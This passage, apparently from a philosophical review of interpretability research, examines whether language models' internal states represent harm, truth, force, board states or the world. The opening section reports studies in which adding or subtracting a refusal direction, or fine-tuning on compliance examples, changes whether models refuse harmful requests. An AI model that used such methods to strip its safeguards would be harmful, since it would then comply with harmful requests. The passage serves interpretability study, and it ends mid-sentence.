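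Zhao and colleagues examined activations at the last word of the request and at the last of the fixed markers that the chat format adds after it. At each point, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it accepted. For each unusual request, they calculated which average its activations h resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(h, μ(accepted harmless))

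Here cos measures how closely two directions match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. At the end of the request, the harmful requests that the models accepted mostly resembled other harmful requests, and the harmless requests that they refused mostly resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the markers, the pattern reversed. So in these cases the earlier state tracks whether the request is harmful, and the later state tracks whether the model refuses it.

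Holding the consequence fixed leads to the same conclusion. Among requests that Llama 2 refused, harmless ones had much lower harmfulness scores than harmful ones. Many of the harmful requests it accepted still had positive scores.

The refused harmless requests all came from one dataset, and other requests from that dataset helped define the harmless average. A shared style could therefore explain why the refused ones landed on the harmless side, but it would not by itself explain why they landed on the refused side by the end of the markers.

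The differences between the averages also give a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, and adding the refusal direction raised it to 100%. These results don't distinguish the two directions, because a model that came to treat a request as harmful would also refuse it. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer for a harmful request was now a word of agreement. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

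This test can distinguish a change in the model's judgment from a push towards refusing, because the two now have opposite effects. The results suggest that the refusal direction is not about harmfulness. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce affirmative answers, so it may be about saying no in general, or it may only make words like "no" more likely without representing anything.

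The evidence for the harmfulness direction has also become less clear. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models. Adding a harm direction changed 33% of the judgments in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter version that matched the size of the added vectors and included a random direction for comparison, adding the harm direction to Llama changed no judgments and pushed replies towards "safe".

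Zhao and colleagues also trained models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with other harmful requests, while their harmfulness scores hardly changed. This seems to be another way of breaking the link between harmfulness and refusal. But they report similar results for the refusal representation, which is puzzling, because a state that tracks refusal ought to change when the refusals stop.

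Several studies measure the angle between the harm and refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the change that accompanies refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the similarity varies with depth and is lowest in the late layers. These angles are evidence about the vehicles of representation, but they don't settle what the directions are about, because two directions at right angles could both be about harm.

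A close match can also be misleading. In the open model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 between the two directions at the end of the request, but explains that the study built both from overlapping sets of requests. If nearly all the refused examples are also the harmful ones, a researcher will find a single direction whether or not the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately.

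To explain why refusals succeed, we need to know what they depend on. Reblitz-Richardson examined this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of matched requests that led to opposite moral judgments. The study copied activations from one request to the other, but only along a set of directions that track moral content, and measured how much of the effect of a complete copy this reproduced. For moral judgment, the share rose from 0.05 to 0.66 as the number of directions grew from 1 to 16. For refusal, it reached 0.27 with three directions and then stayed roughly level. A single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal.

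OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend more on harm than on wider moral content, although the study's confidence interval for the contrast with judgment includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and the harm direction only 0.59, so that model's refusals seem to depend on more than harm. If this is right, states with different contents produce the same behaviour in the two models, and a researcher could not infer the content from the refusals. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, which makes it hard to explain the success of its refusals in terms of harm.

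### Orbits and the law of force

Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between two bodies depends on their masses and on the distance r between them:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation implies the elliptical orbits that Kepler had described earlier. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model learns about the gravitational force by learning to predict orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on one sequence of positions from each of 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

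Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further on examples of the force, rather than looking for force with a probe, to see how it would generalise. They then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on a single mass, through the cosine of a cosine. When they repeated the procedure with a simple predictor that was given the true masses and positions, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

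Part of this task was impossible because different forces can have the same consequence. A heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit around the same star, although the force on the heavy one is greater. The simulation ignored the pull between planets, so positions revealed almost nothing about a planet's mass, and no state computed from them could distinguish the two forces. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the model two force values from each test system, so that only the distance still varied within each system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and again got a false law, so the missing masses are not the whole explanation.

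These experiments test what a model readily learns next, which is not quite the same as what its states are about. Vafa and colleagues' own results for Othello show the difference. Under the rules of the game, the legal moves are a logical consequence of the board, and different boards can have the same legal moves. After some training on arbitrary labels for boards, a transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The model relied on the legal moves, but not only on them. Learning to predict moves had also raised its accuracy on a new task, judging which player had more pieces, from 75% to 96%, even though a list of legal moves does not generally reveal who has more.

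Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, explain the failure with orbits differently. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own initially random vector. Liu and colleagues found that a linear map from the trained vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and argue that the model could not work out distances, let alone forces. This is probably part of the explanation, but they examined only the vectors at the model's input, and a model that predicts positions so well may have a better map in its later layers.

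Liu and colleagues then trained their own models on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates, and varied how many past positions a model could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

They conclude that the model with 100 positions fits an ellipse and continues the curve, and that the model with two positions computes the force. If so, a probe can recover force with an R² of about 0.9 from a model that does not use it. The model with 100 positions also made more accurate predictions, so predicting orbits well does not require a representation of force.

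The difference between the two models makes sense. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where a is the acceleration. A model that sees only two positions needs something like the last term, while a model that sees 100 can fit the whole curve. But Liu and colleagues did not alter the force or the ellipse inside their models to find out which one the predictions depended on.

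It is also unclear whether the model with two positions represents *force*. All the orbits in this dataset are around the same star, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position, and its magnitude is always 1/r². The planets' masses play no part, so force and acceleration always match. To separate acceleration from position, a researcher would have to vary the star's mass, so that two planets at the same distance accelerated differently. To separate force from acceleration, the dataset would need planets of different masses and some evidence of those masses.

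## Whether models' representations respect logical consequence

Logical consequences are a useful test of what a network's internal states represent, because we know in advance how a state about a proposition ought to relate to states about its consequences. If it rained and the sprinkler ran, then it must have rained. A usual effect, by contrast, can fail to follow its cause, as when a roof keeps the pavement dry in the rain.

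### Topic, truth and computation

The question whether a network's states respect logical consequence has three versions:

- **Topic:** if a state is about P, is it also about whatever P entails?
- **Truth:** if a model represents P as true, does it also represent the consequences of P as true?
- **Computation:** could somebody work out the consequences of P from the state, whether or not the model does?

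Suppose the street model represents that it rained. It follows that "It rained or the bank was shut" is true, but the rain state isn't about the bank, since all four theories of subject matter reject the rule that topics carry over to consequences. If the model never processes anything about the bank, it probably has no active state that represents the "or" statement as true, although anyone who can read the rain state can infer that it is. If the model is later given the "or" statement and represents it as true, the rain state is still not about the bank.

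What can be computed also depends on who or what is computing. A chess position and the rules together entail the result of perfect play, but for most positions nobody can work it out.

Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given time, from *dispositional* ones, which are typically inactive but can become active. In a network, activations would encode the occurrent attitudes and weights the dispositional ones. No network could hold every consequence of its beliefs active at once, so it is more reasonable to ask whether the model would represent a consequence as true when given it as input. Most experiments test something like this.

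### Truth directions and negation

A *truth direction* is a direction in activation space that is said to separate true statements from false ones. To find one, researchers give a model labelled statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India", record the activations at the last word in one layer, and either fit a linear probe or take the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, chose the layer where the gap between true and false statements was largest relative to the spread within each group.

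They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones. The probes' success therefore depends on the model's training, though they may be separating the statements by something other than truth.

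Negation can help show whether a direction in a model's representations tracks truth or something else. A direction that tracks truth should put "Paris is not in France" on the false side, while one that tracks only whether a city and a country go together should put it on the true side. Levinstein and Herrmann tried this test on an existing probe in 2023. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that the probe's accuracy on a dataset of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negations, even with some training on other negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark found that truth seemed to lie along different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. Bürger and colleagues (2024) then designed a probe to account for this difference.

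Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the same statements with "not" inserted.

| Model | Topics on which the probes beat chance (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

They conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes, and that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, because the choice of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. This is plausible, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a score of six out of six doesn't mean the probes judged negations well.

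The failures are also ambiguous. A model might represent the truth of affirmative statements along one direction and the truth of negated statements along another. Such a model would handle negation perfectly, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements could still fail on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark considered a similar hypothesis. To test it, a researcher could train a separate probe on negated statements about other topics and check whether the two probes assign opposite truth values to each statement and its negation.

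### Conjunction and disjunction

Bao and colleagues also trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All four kinds of probe beat chance on both. The probes did notably better on "and" for three of the topics, and Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model.

Beating chance is a very low bar here. The test statements come from Bürger and colleagues, and *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) explains how they are built: about half of the compounds are true, and the truth of one part is independent of the truth of the other. If both parts of a conjunction are equally likely to be true, each must be true with probability √0.5, or about 0.71. Now imagine a probe that ignores the first part and judges the second perfectly. In true conjunctions the second part is always true, and in false ones it is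 true 41% of the time. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = 0.59 + 0.41/2 ≈ 0.79

The figure for disjunctions is the same. So a probe could score well above chance without combining the two parts at all.

A probe could score perfectly even if the activations encoded only how many of the two parts are true. That count is two for true conjunctions and lower for false ones, so the AUROC for "and" would be 1. It is at least one for true disjunctions and zero for false ones, so the AUROC for "or" would also be 1. A better test would compare "A and B" with "A or B" when only A is true. The parts are the same, but only the "or" statement is true, so a probe can rank them correctly only if the activations reflect the connective.

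Bao and colleagues picked a single layer for each model, which may also have made the results look worse than they should. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better in later layers as sentences become more logically complex. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to a person who judges A, then B, and only then their combination.

### Standards for belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of the representation as a belief.

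- *Accuracy*: what we decode from it is mostly true, on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it is logically consistent, or obeys the laws of probability, and extends to logical combinations of sentences.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

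Coherence is the closure requirement. The laws of probability imply that if A entails B, then

Pr(B) ≥ Pr(A)

so a model should never be more confident of a statement than of its consequence. This is closure of truth, not of topic.

A model can meet this requirement without believing everything that follows from its beliefs taken together. If belief requires only a high probability, a perfectly coherent model can believe each of two statements without believing their conjunction, because the conjunction can be less probable than either statement. For the same reason, a signal that falls short of certainty can carry two pieces of information separately but not together.

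Coherence also doesn't show that a state is about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein mention other properties that could pass the test, including being true in some other possible world and being believed by most Westerners. The second example isn't quite right, since most Westerners could believe A and most could believe B while few believed both. But truth in another possible world respects every logical consequence, so a state could be perfectly coherent while tracking what is true in that world instead of ours. This is why they also want the state to be accurate and the model to use it.

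Testing whether probes transfer from affirmative to negated statements mixes two of these standards, coherence and uniformity. A model with separate directions for the two kinds of statement could satisfy coherence but fail uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that keeps a representation useful to us, and they expect what counts as uniform to change as decoding methods improve.

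Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, ran the most detailed recent test of coherence, on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes to classify statements as true, false or neither, using statements about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk, as the "neither" examples. They then probed sentences of the form "Given x, P". In the three-valued logic they use, such a sentence is neither true nor false when x is false, and otherwise has the same value as P. It can be true only if P is true, so its probability of being true should not exceed P's.

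At most 0.21% of the pairs met this constraint and three similar ones exactly. But making the probabilities coherent required only small adjustments, with medians of 0.015 for statements about cities, 0.052 for medical statements and 0.062 for word definitions. Dies and colleagues call this approximate coherence. However, they trained the probe for "Given x, P" on labels that already follow the three-valued logic, and a probe that reproduces coherent labels accurately will be nearly coherent itself. The small adjustments therefore add less evidence beyond the probe's accuracy than they seem to.

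### Changing a stored fact

Another approach is to change a fact a model has stored and see whether the model's answers about the consequences of that fact change too. Researchers call these further changes *ripple effects*. In a 2022 study that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues looked for where the language model GPT-J stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations in different layers to see which brought the answer back. When they edited one of the middle layers that did, the model answered "Rome" instead.

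The edited model's outputs reflected only some of the consequences. It advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. Chalmers concludes that the method does not reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

This pattern would be odd if the model merely reasoned badly, because getting from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to "Rome has a tower called the Eiffel Tower" takes one easy step, while the travel advice also requires some knowledge of travel. The edit may have changed only what the model associates with the words "Eiffel Tower", which appear in a request for travel advice but not in the unfinished sentence about Rome. However, Rome has other towers, so completing the sentence with one of them would not contradict the edited fact. A fairer test would ask which city contains the tower built for the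 1889 World's Fair, without naming the tower.

Logic alone doesn't determine how far an edit should spread. The model presumably also stored that the tower stands near the Seine and that the Seine flows through Paris. Together these conflict with the edited fact, and logic requires dropping at least one of the three, but not any particular one. So an incomplete ripple effect may be a sign of conflicting beliefs rather than of a state that lacked the right content. Dies and colleagues take research on editing to suggest that models don't store facts as isolated entries, because revising one can affect others. That is compatible with Chalmers's doubts, since the effects on related answers need not be the ones logic requires.

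### What a chess position entails

If a network represented a whole chess position, that representation would determine whether the king is in check, even if the network had no state for check. Allen (2021) raised this possibility in *Neural Networks and Denotation* and investigated which properties of a position can be read from a network. Allen trained a small network on more than 600,000 boards from expert games to predict which piece the player would move, and its predictions were right on 37% of test boards. Allen then trained "observer" models to predict three other properties of each board from the network's activations.

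The main measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of "yes" answers that are correct and R is the share of actual cases that the observer finds. For whether White has the more valuable pieces, a linear observer scored 0.86, and so did an observer that saw only one neuron. Allen concludes that single neurons can denote this property.

But White had the advantage on 76% of boards, so a rule that always answers "yes" would have a precision of 0.76, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86 without using any information from the network. The same calculation is possible for the other two properties.

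| Property | Share of boards | F1 for always "yes" | F1 for linear observer | F1 for convolutional observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White has more valuable pieces | 76% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| White is in check | 4.7% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| White has too few pieces to win | 0.06% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.13 |

By this measure, the linear observers detected none of the properties. Their accuracies of 95% for check and 99% for too few pieces are no higher than always answering "no" would achieve. The convolutional observer, a larger network, did somewhat better than a constant answer on all three properties, which is modest evidence that a sufficiently powerful observer can compute them from the activations.

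Allen began by distinguishing concepts that neurons denote from concepts that the activations merely entail. But Allen's definition counts neurons as denoting a property whenever some observer can predict it well enough from them, which removes the distinction. Being able to predict a property from the chess network's neurons is not evidence that the network computed it.

Two other studies, both of language, raise the same problem. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) represents a sentence by the probabilities a model assigns to various continuations of it. It compares these probabilities for two sentences to infer which one entails the other, and the results largely agree with human judgments. The test assumes that one of the sentences entails the other and decides only the direction. The researchers also calculate the entailment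 relation themselves, and they accept that it may not be explicit in the model's activations.

The probabilities that language models state are often incoherent. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) recovers more coherent ones from the models' internal states. But the method enforces the laws of probability, so the coherence of its results is weak evidence about the model. More significantly, the recovered probabilities were close to the true ones.

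### Wrong content or imperfect reasoning

If a model's internal state fails to respect a logical consequence of a proposition, the state may not be about that proposition, or the model may just reason imperfectly. A person can accept the axioms of geometry, doubt a theorem that follows from them, and still have beliefs about triangles. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that people also show the kinds of contradiction that critics find in language models.

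This defence works much better when someone overlooks a consequence that takes several steps to derive than when they accept both a sentence and its negation. Someone who regularly accepted both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would give us little reason to think that they had any view about where Paris is.

The two explanations also predict different errors. If a direction tracks whether a city and a country go together, it should rank negated statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0 rather than 0.5. If the model reasons imperfectly, it should make more errors as the reasoning gets longer and fewer when it has room to work things out. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. It reports that modern reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, generally satisfy basic laws of probability when they give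 all their estimates in one dialogue. Without reasoning, models were inconsistent over a series of experiments and could not reliably compute simple updated probabilities.

The same study found incoherence between separate conversations, which it attributes to the lack of a persistent shared representation. This finding supports the view that the models can apply the rules. But it is a difficulty for the idea that a stable internal state represents the proposition, because the models' consistency seems to depend on being able to reread their earlier answers.

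*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes that we treat a model as a mixture of views, each with a probability, instead of looking for a single coherent view. This can explain why a model's answers vary. But if A entails B, a fixed mixture of consistent views still obeys Pr(B) ≥ Pr(A), because B is true on every view where A is. The proposal can therefore explain violations only if some of the views are inconsistent or the wording of the question changes the mixture.

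Dies and colleagues' results suggest that wording does matter. In the typical model, a medical belief fell below the threshold for belief about 29% of the time when the model supposed another medical claim that it did not reject. Claims about different drugs are rarely relevant to one another, so this doesn't look like a failure to follow a long argument. The figure depends on how the probabilities are estimated, and with another method, the beliefs appeared much more stable.

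Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, argue that language models cannot learn entailment. A entails B only if B is true in every possible circumstance in which A is, so a model that understood entailment would have to understand "every" over infinitely many cases. Their proof considers longer and longer lists of blue objects. A language model multiplies the probabilities of successive items, so the probability of a long enough list falls below any fixed threshold, even though the list is consistent with "Every object is blue". But a list's low probability doesn't make it unlikely to be consistent with the sentence. Even a perfect logician would consider any particular sequence of a million coin tosses extremely improbable. The proof therefore doesn't seem to rule out a model that reasons reliably about ordinary cases.

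Wrong content is a better explanation than imperfect reasoning for why the direction in Llama-2-7B failed on negations of all six topics, although the model may represent truth in some other way. Imperfect reasoning is more plausible for the larger Llama models, but the tests with "and" and "or" are too easy to show that their truth directions are about truth.

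## Whether a text model's states concern text or the world

A text model takes in only text. If a researcher found a direction that perfectly separated true statements from false ones, the direction might track which statements are true, or only which ones fit what people usually write.

The wet-street feature raises the same doubt. Wet pavement leads a reporter to write certain words, and those words activate the feature. The feature has *proximal* content if it is about the words, the near end of this chain, and *distal* content if it is about the pavement, the far end. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the parallel problem in vision. A dog causes a state in someone's brain, but so do the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina.

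### Why information always favours the text

Once the weights are fixed, the text determines the feature's activation, so the feature can't carry more information about the pavement than about the text. The two amounts are equal if every report is true. Suppose instead that reporters falsely report a downpour on 10% of dry days. The feature then carries 0.99 bits about whether the report implies wet pavement, but only 0.69 bits about whether the pavement is wet.

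Holding the text fixed also favours the text. Among days with exactly the same report, the feature never varies with the pavement:

I(W; F | T) = 0

where W is whether the pavement is wet, F is whether the feature fires and T is the text. But this argument proves too much. If we held fixed everything that reaches a person's sense organs, what they see wouldn't vary with the scene either, and we don't conclude that people see only their own retinas.

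It is also hard to say which property of the text the feature tracks. No rule of spelling or grammar picks out "it poured until noon", "the sprinkler ran" and "the pavement was soaked". The obvious similarity is that they describe days with wet pavement. Someone who thinks the feature is only about text has to describe what the phrases share without mentioning pavements. The best candidate is probably that similar words, such as "slippery", tend to follow all three.

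### The case for text only

In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020), two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and sends plausible replies. An islander may use "coconut" to refer to coconuts, but the octopus cannot connect the signal with the fruit.

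Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This counts against the prediction but not against the intuition behind the story, which is that even an octopus with perfect replies would mean nothing by "coconut".

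The way developers train models provides a more definite argument. In the first stage, called pre-training, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log P(next token | preceding tokens)

where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss depends only on text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people hear about it. "Warsaw" is now the wrong answer to a question about the capital, but it is still the most likely next word, so a model that produces it succeeds by the standard of pre-training. More generally, if the most likely continuation of a text is false, pre-training does nothing to discourage it.

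A model whose inputs and outputs are all text is a challenge for anyone who thinks that content depends on what explains a system's success. Such a model may not perform any task that involves coconuts or capitals, and tracking words would be enough to explain its success at predicting text.

But representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words, as Goldstein and Levinstein argue. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term *redescription fallacy* for the inference that a model does nothing but predict tokens, since that is what pre-training rewarded. Williams also allows that a pre-trained model might represent the world as an intermediate step. Given a text by someone who is bad at geography, the model might first work out the true capital and then adjust its answer towards a likely mistake. Or it might go directly from the country's name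 to the words that usually accompany it. The loss is the same in both cases, so the training objective doesn't settle which one the model does.

### The case for the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière use *referential grounding* to mean the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. They propose two conditions for it. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

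They think that text can satisfy the condition on information because the people who write it live in the world. We learn about quarks and ancient cities largely from books, diagrams and instruments. Williams objects that people often write about absent, future or imaginary things, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. This objection is stronger for passing conditions, such as whether a street is wet, than for lasting ones, such as where Paris is, because texts can agree about those wherever their writers are.

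Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training to satisfy the condition on selection. People rate a model's answers, for example on whether they are helpful and honest, and developers train the model to give answers that would get high ratings. An answer's accuracy depends on the world, so a state that helps the model give accurate answers may survive because of the information it carries about the world. Williams largely agrees. For a model trained this way, "Warsaw" becomes a mistake once the capital has moved, even if it is still the most likely next word.

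However, people reward the answers they believe, and raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would go on rewarding "Warsaw". Goldstein and Levinstein describe later training as telling people what they want to hear, and mention this as an initial reason for scepticism. A defender might point out that a beaver's splash means danger even if most splashes are false alarms, but diving helps the beaver only when the danger is real. A false answer earns the model as much reward as a true one if the rater believes it, so the comparison seems to favour *what raters accept* as the content. The case that the model's states concern the world is stronger when developers check answers against measurements or reliable records.

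It is also unclear which states later training selects. The street feature might form during pre-training and survive afterwards only because nothing weakened it.

In a 2026 Brains Blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat their claim that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model to represent the world. A model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels, which are inputs just as words are, and not the things pictured. Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't help either if a separate system controls the robot's movements.

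They think some newer models are different because their training combines perception with action. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series learn from images, language, the robot's bodily states and sequences of actions. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the system choose actions that change the world in the intended way. This is a better reason than human ratings to think the states are about things in the world, since a robot that misjudges where a cup is will fail to pick it up, whatever anyone believes. But if training rewards a model only for reproducing recorded movements, success again depends on matching a record rather than on picking up the cup.

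### Othello

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough for a model's states to concern the world, especially in domains with strict rules. The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour.

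In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it any information about the board or the rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on the random games and 5.17% after training on the championship games, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that the model hadn't just memorised games, they trained another version without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

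Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, had an error rate of 1.7% at the model's best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model.

Such a probe might recover the sequence of moves and compute the board from it. To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The results on these boards are particularly good evidence, because the altered state can't simply stand for a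 different sequence of legal moves.

In 2023 a simpler description of the board's encoding emerged. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Accuracy rose to 99.6%, compared with about 75% for linear probes that looked for black and white. We can see why by writing c = 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and p = 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The quantity the model encodes is

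m = c·p

which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply m by p, and a linear probe can only add. Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's predictions by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier and more complicated intervention.

The moves completely determine the board, which limits what these results show about whether the model's states concern text or the world. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, so a state that tracks the board discards some differences between texts. That is good evidence that the model doesn't rely only on which moves tend to follow which. But a program generated the random games, so there were no physical discs for the model to represent.

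The model's encoding of empty squares shows how closely the board is tied to the text. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "empty" was nearly opposite to the direction the first layer uses to record that a move has been played, with an average cosine of −0.86. Apart from the four central squares, which are full from the start, a square is empty exactly when its name hasn't appeared in the list of moves. The game has no equivalent of a reporter who invents a downpour, because the moves determine the board. We could say that the model represents an abstract board, much as a calculator might represent numbers, but this wouldn't show that a text model can represent a physical thing such as a pavement.

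In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello results to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy with an unsupervised method. They consider this much stronger evidence that the models learn the board. That seems right, but the board is still a function of the moves, even if all seven models compute it.

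However, Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the model often computed the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use simpler methods at that stage, although changing the represented board still changed its predictions. Millière and Buckner report that further research found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than one consistent method for working out the board. The model may still represent individual squares, but this finding is evidence against its having a single coherent model of the game.

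### Space and time

Geography is a better test because no rule determines a city's location from its name. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models. The models may represent space and time themselves, but the probes could also succeed because the models track patterns of writing, since people tend to mention neighbouring cities together and discuss events alongside others from the same period.

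Williams notes that patterns in writing sometimes do not match geography. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. Such cases could show whether a model relies on patterns in writing or on geography.

Chen and colleagues disrupted two models' geography by pushing cities' activations away from their true coordinates. Williams reports that pushing the activations closer to those coordinates made the models only slightly better at naming a city's country. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models were already doing nearly as well as they could. The same result might occur if the models relied mainly on patterns of writing, because more accurate coordinates would then add little.

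The models in this experiment had also only been pre-trained. Williams argues that the experiment should therefore have measured whether the interventions made the models better at predicting likely text, rather than at giving true answers. For a question such as which country Tokyo is in, the likely answer is also the true one. To tell the two abilities apart, researchers would need questions that people usually get wrong.

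### Whether models converge on reality

If text models and image models develop the same internal structure, the obvious explanation is that both reflect the world. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between text and image models, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

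The argument from agreement between models resembles the argument that a feature is about rain because rain explains wet pavement, full gutters and open umbrellas. But we would also expect models to agree if each tracked only its own medium. The world shapes both photographs and captions, so patterns among pixels may match patterns among words even if neither model represents anything beyond those patterns.

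Landau and Keren object that agreement between models doesn't determine what either model's states represent. If two models have states that respond to dogs and to horses in poor light, we can't tell by comparing them whether both mistake the horses for dogs or both correctly represent *dog or badly lit horse*.

Landau and Keren distinguish a modest version of the hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever process generates their data, from a stronger version, that they learn the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues invite the stronger reading when they compare their hypothesis to the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal how the world is. Landau and Keren are right that similarity scores don't support the stronger version without an account of content. But agreement between models can still be useful evidence, since a structure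 found in only one model is more likely to be an accident of that model's training.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some of the agreement is due to chance. Larger models have more activations in each layer, which raises some similarity scores even when the two sets of activations are unrelated. Larger models also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and that score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared.

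Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one model's items so that, for example, pictures no longer matched their captions. They recalculated the best match each time and found the score τ that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceeded. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

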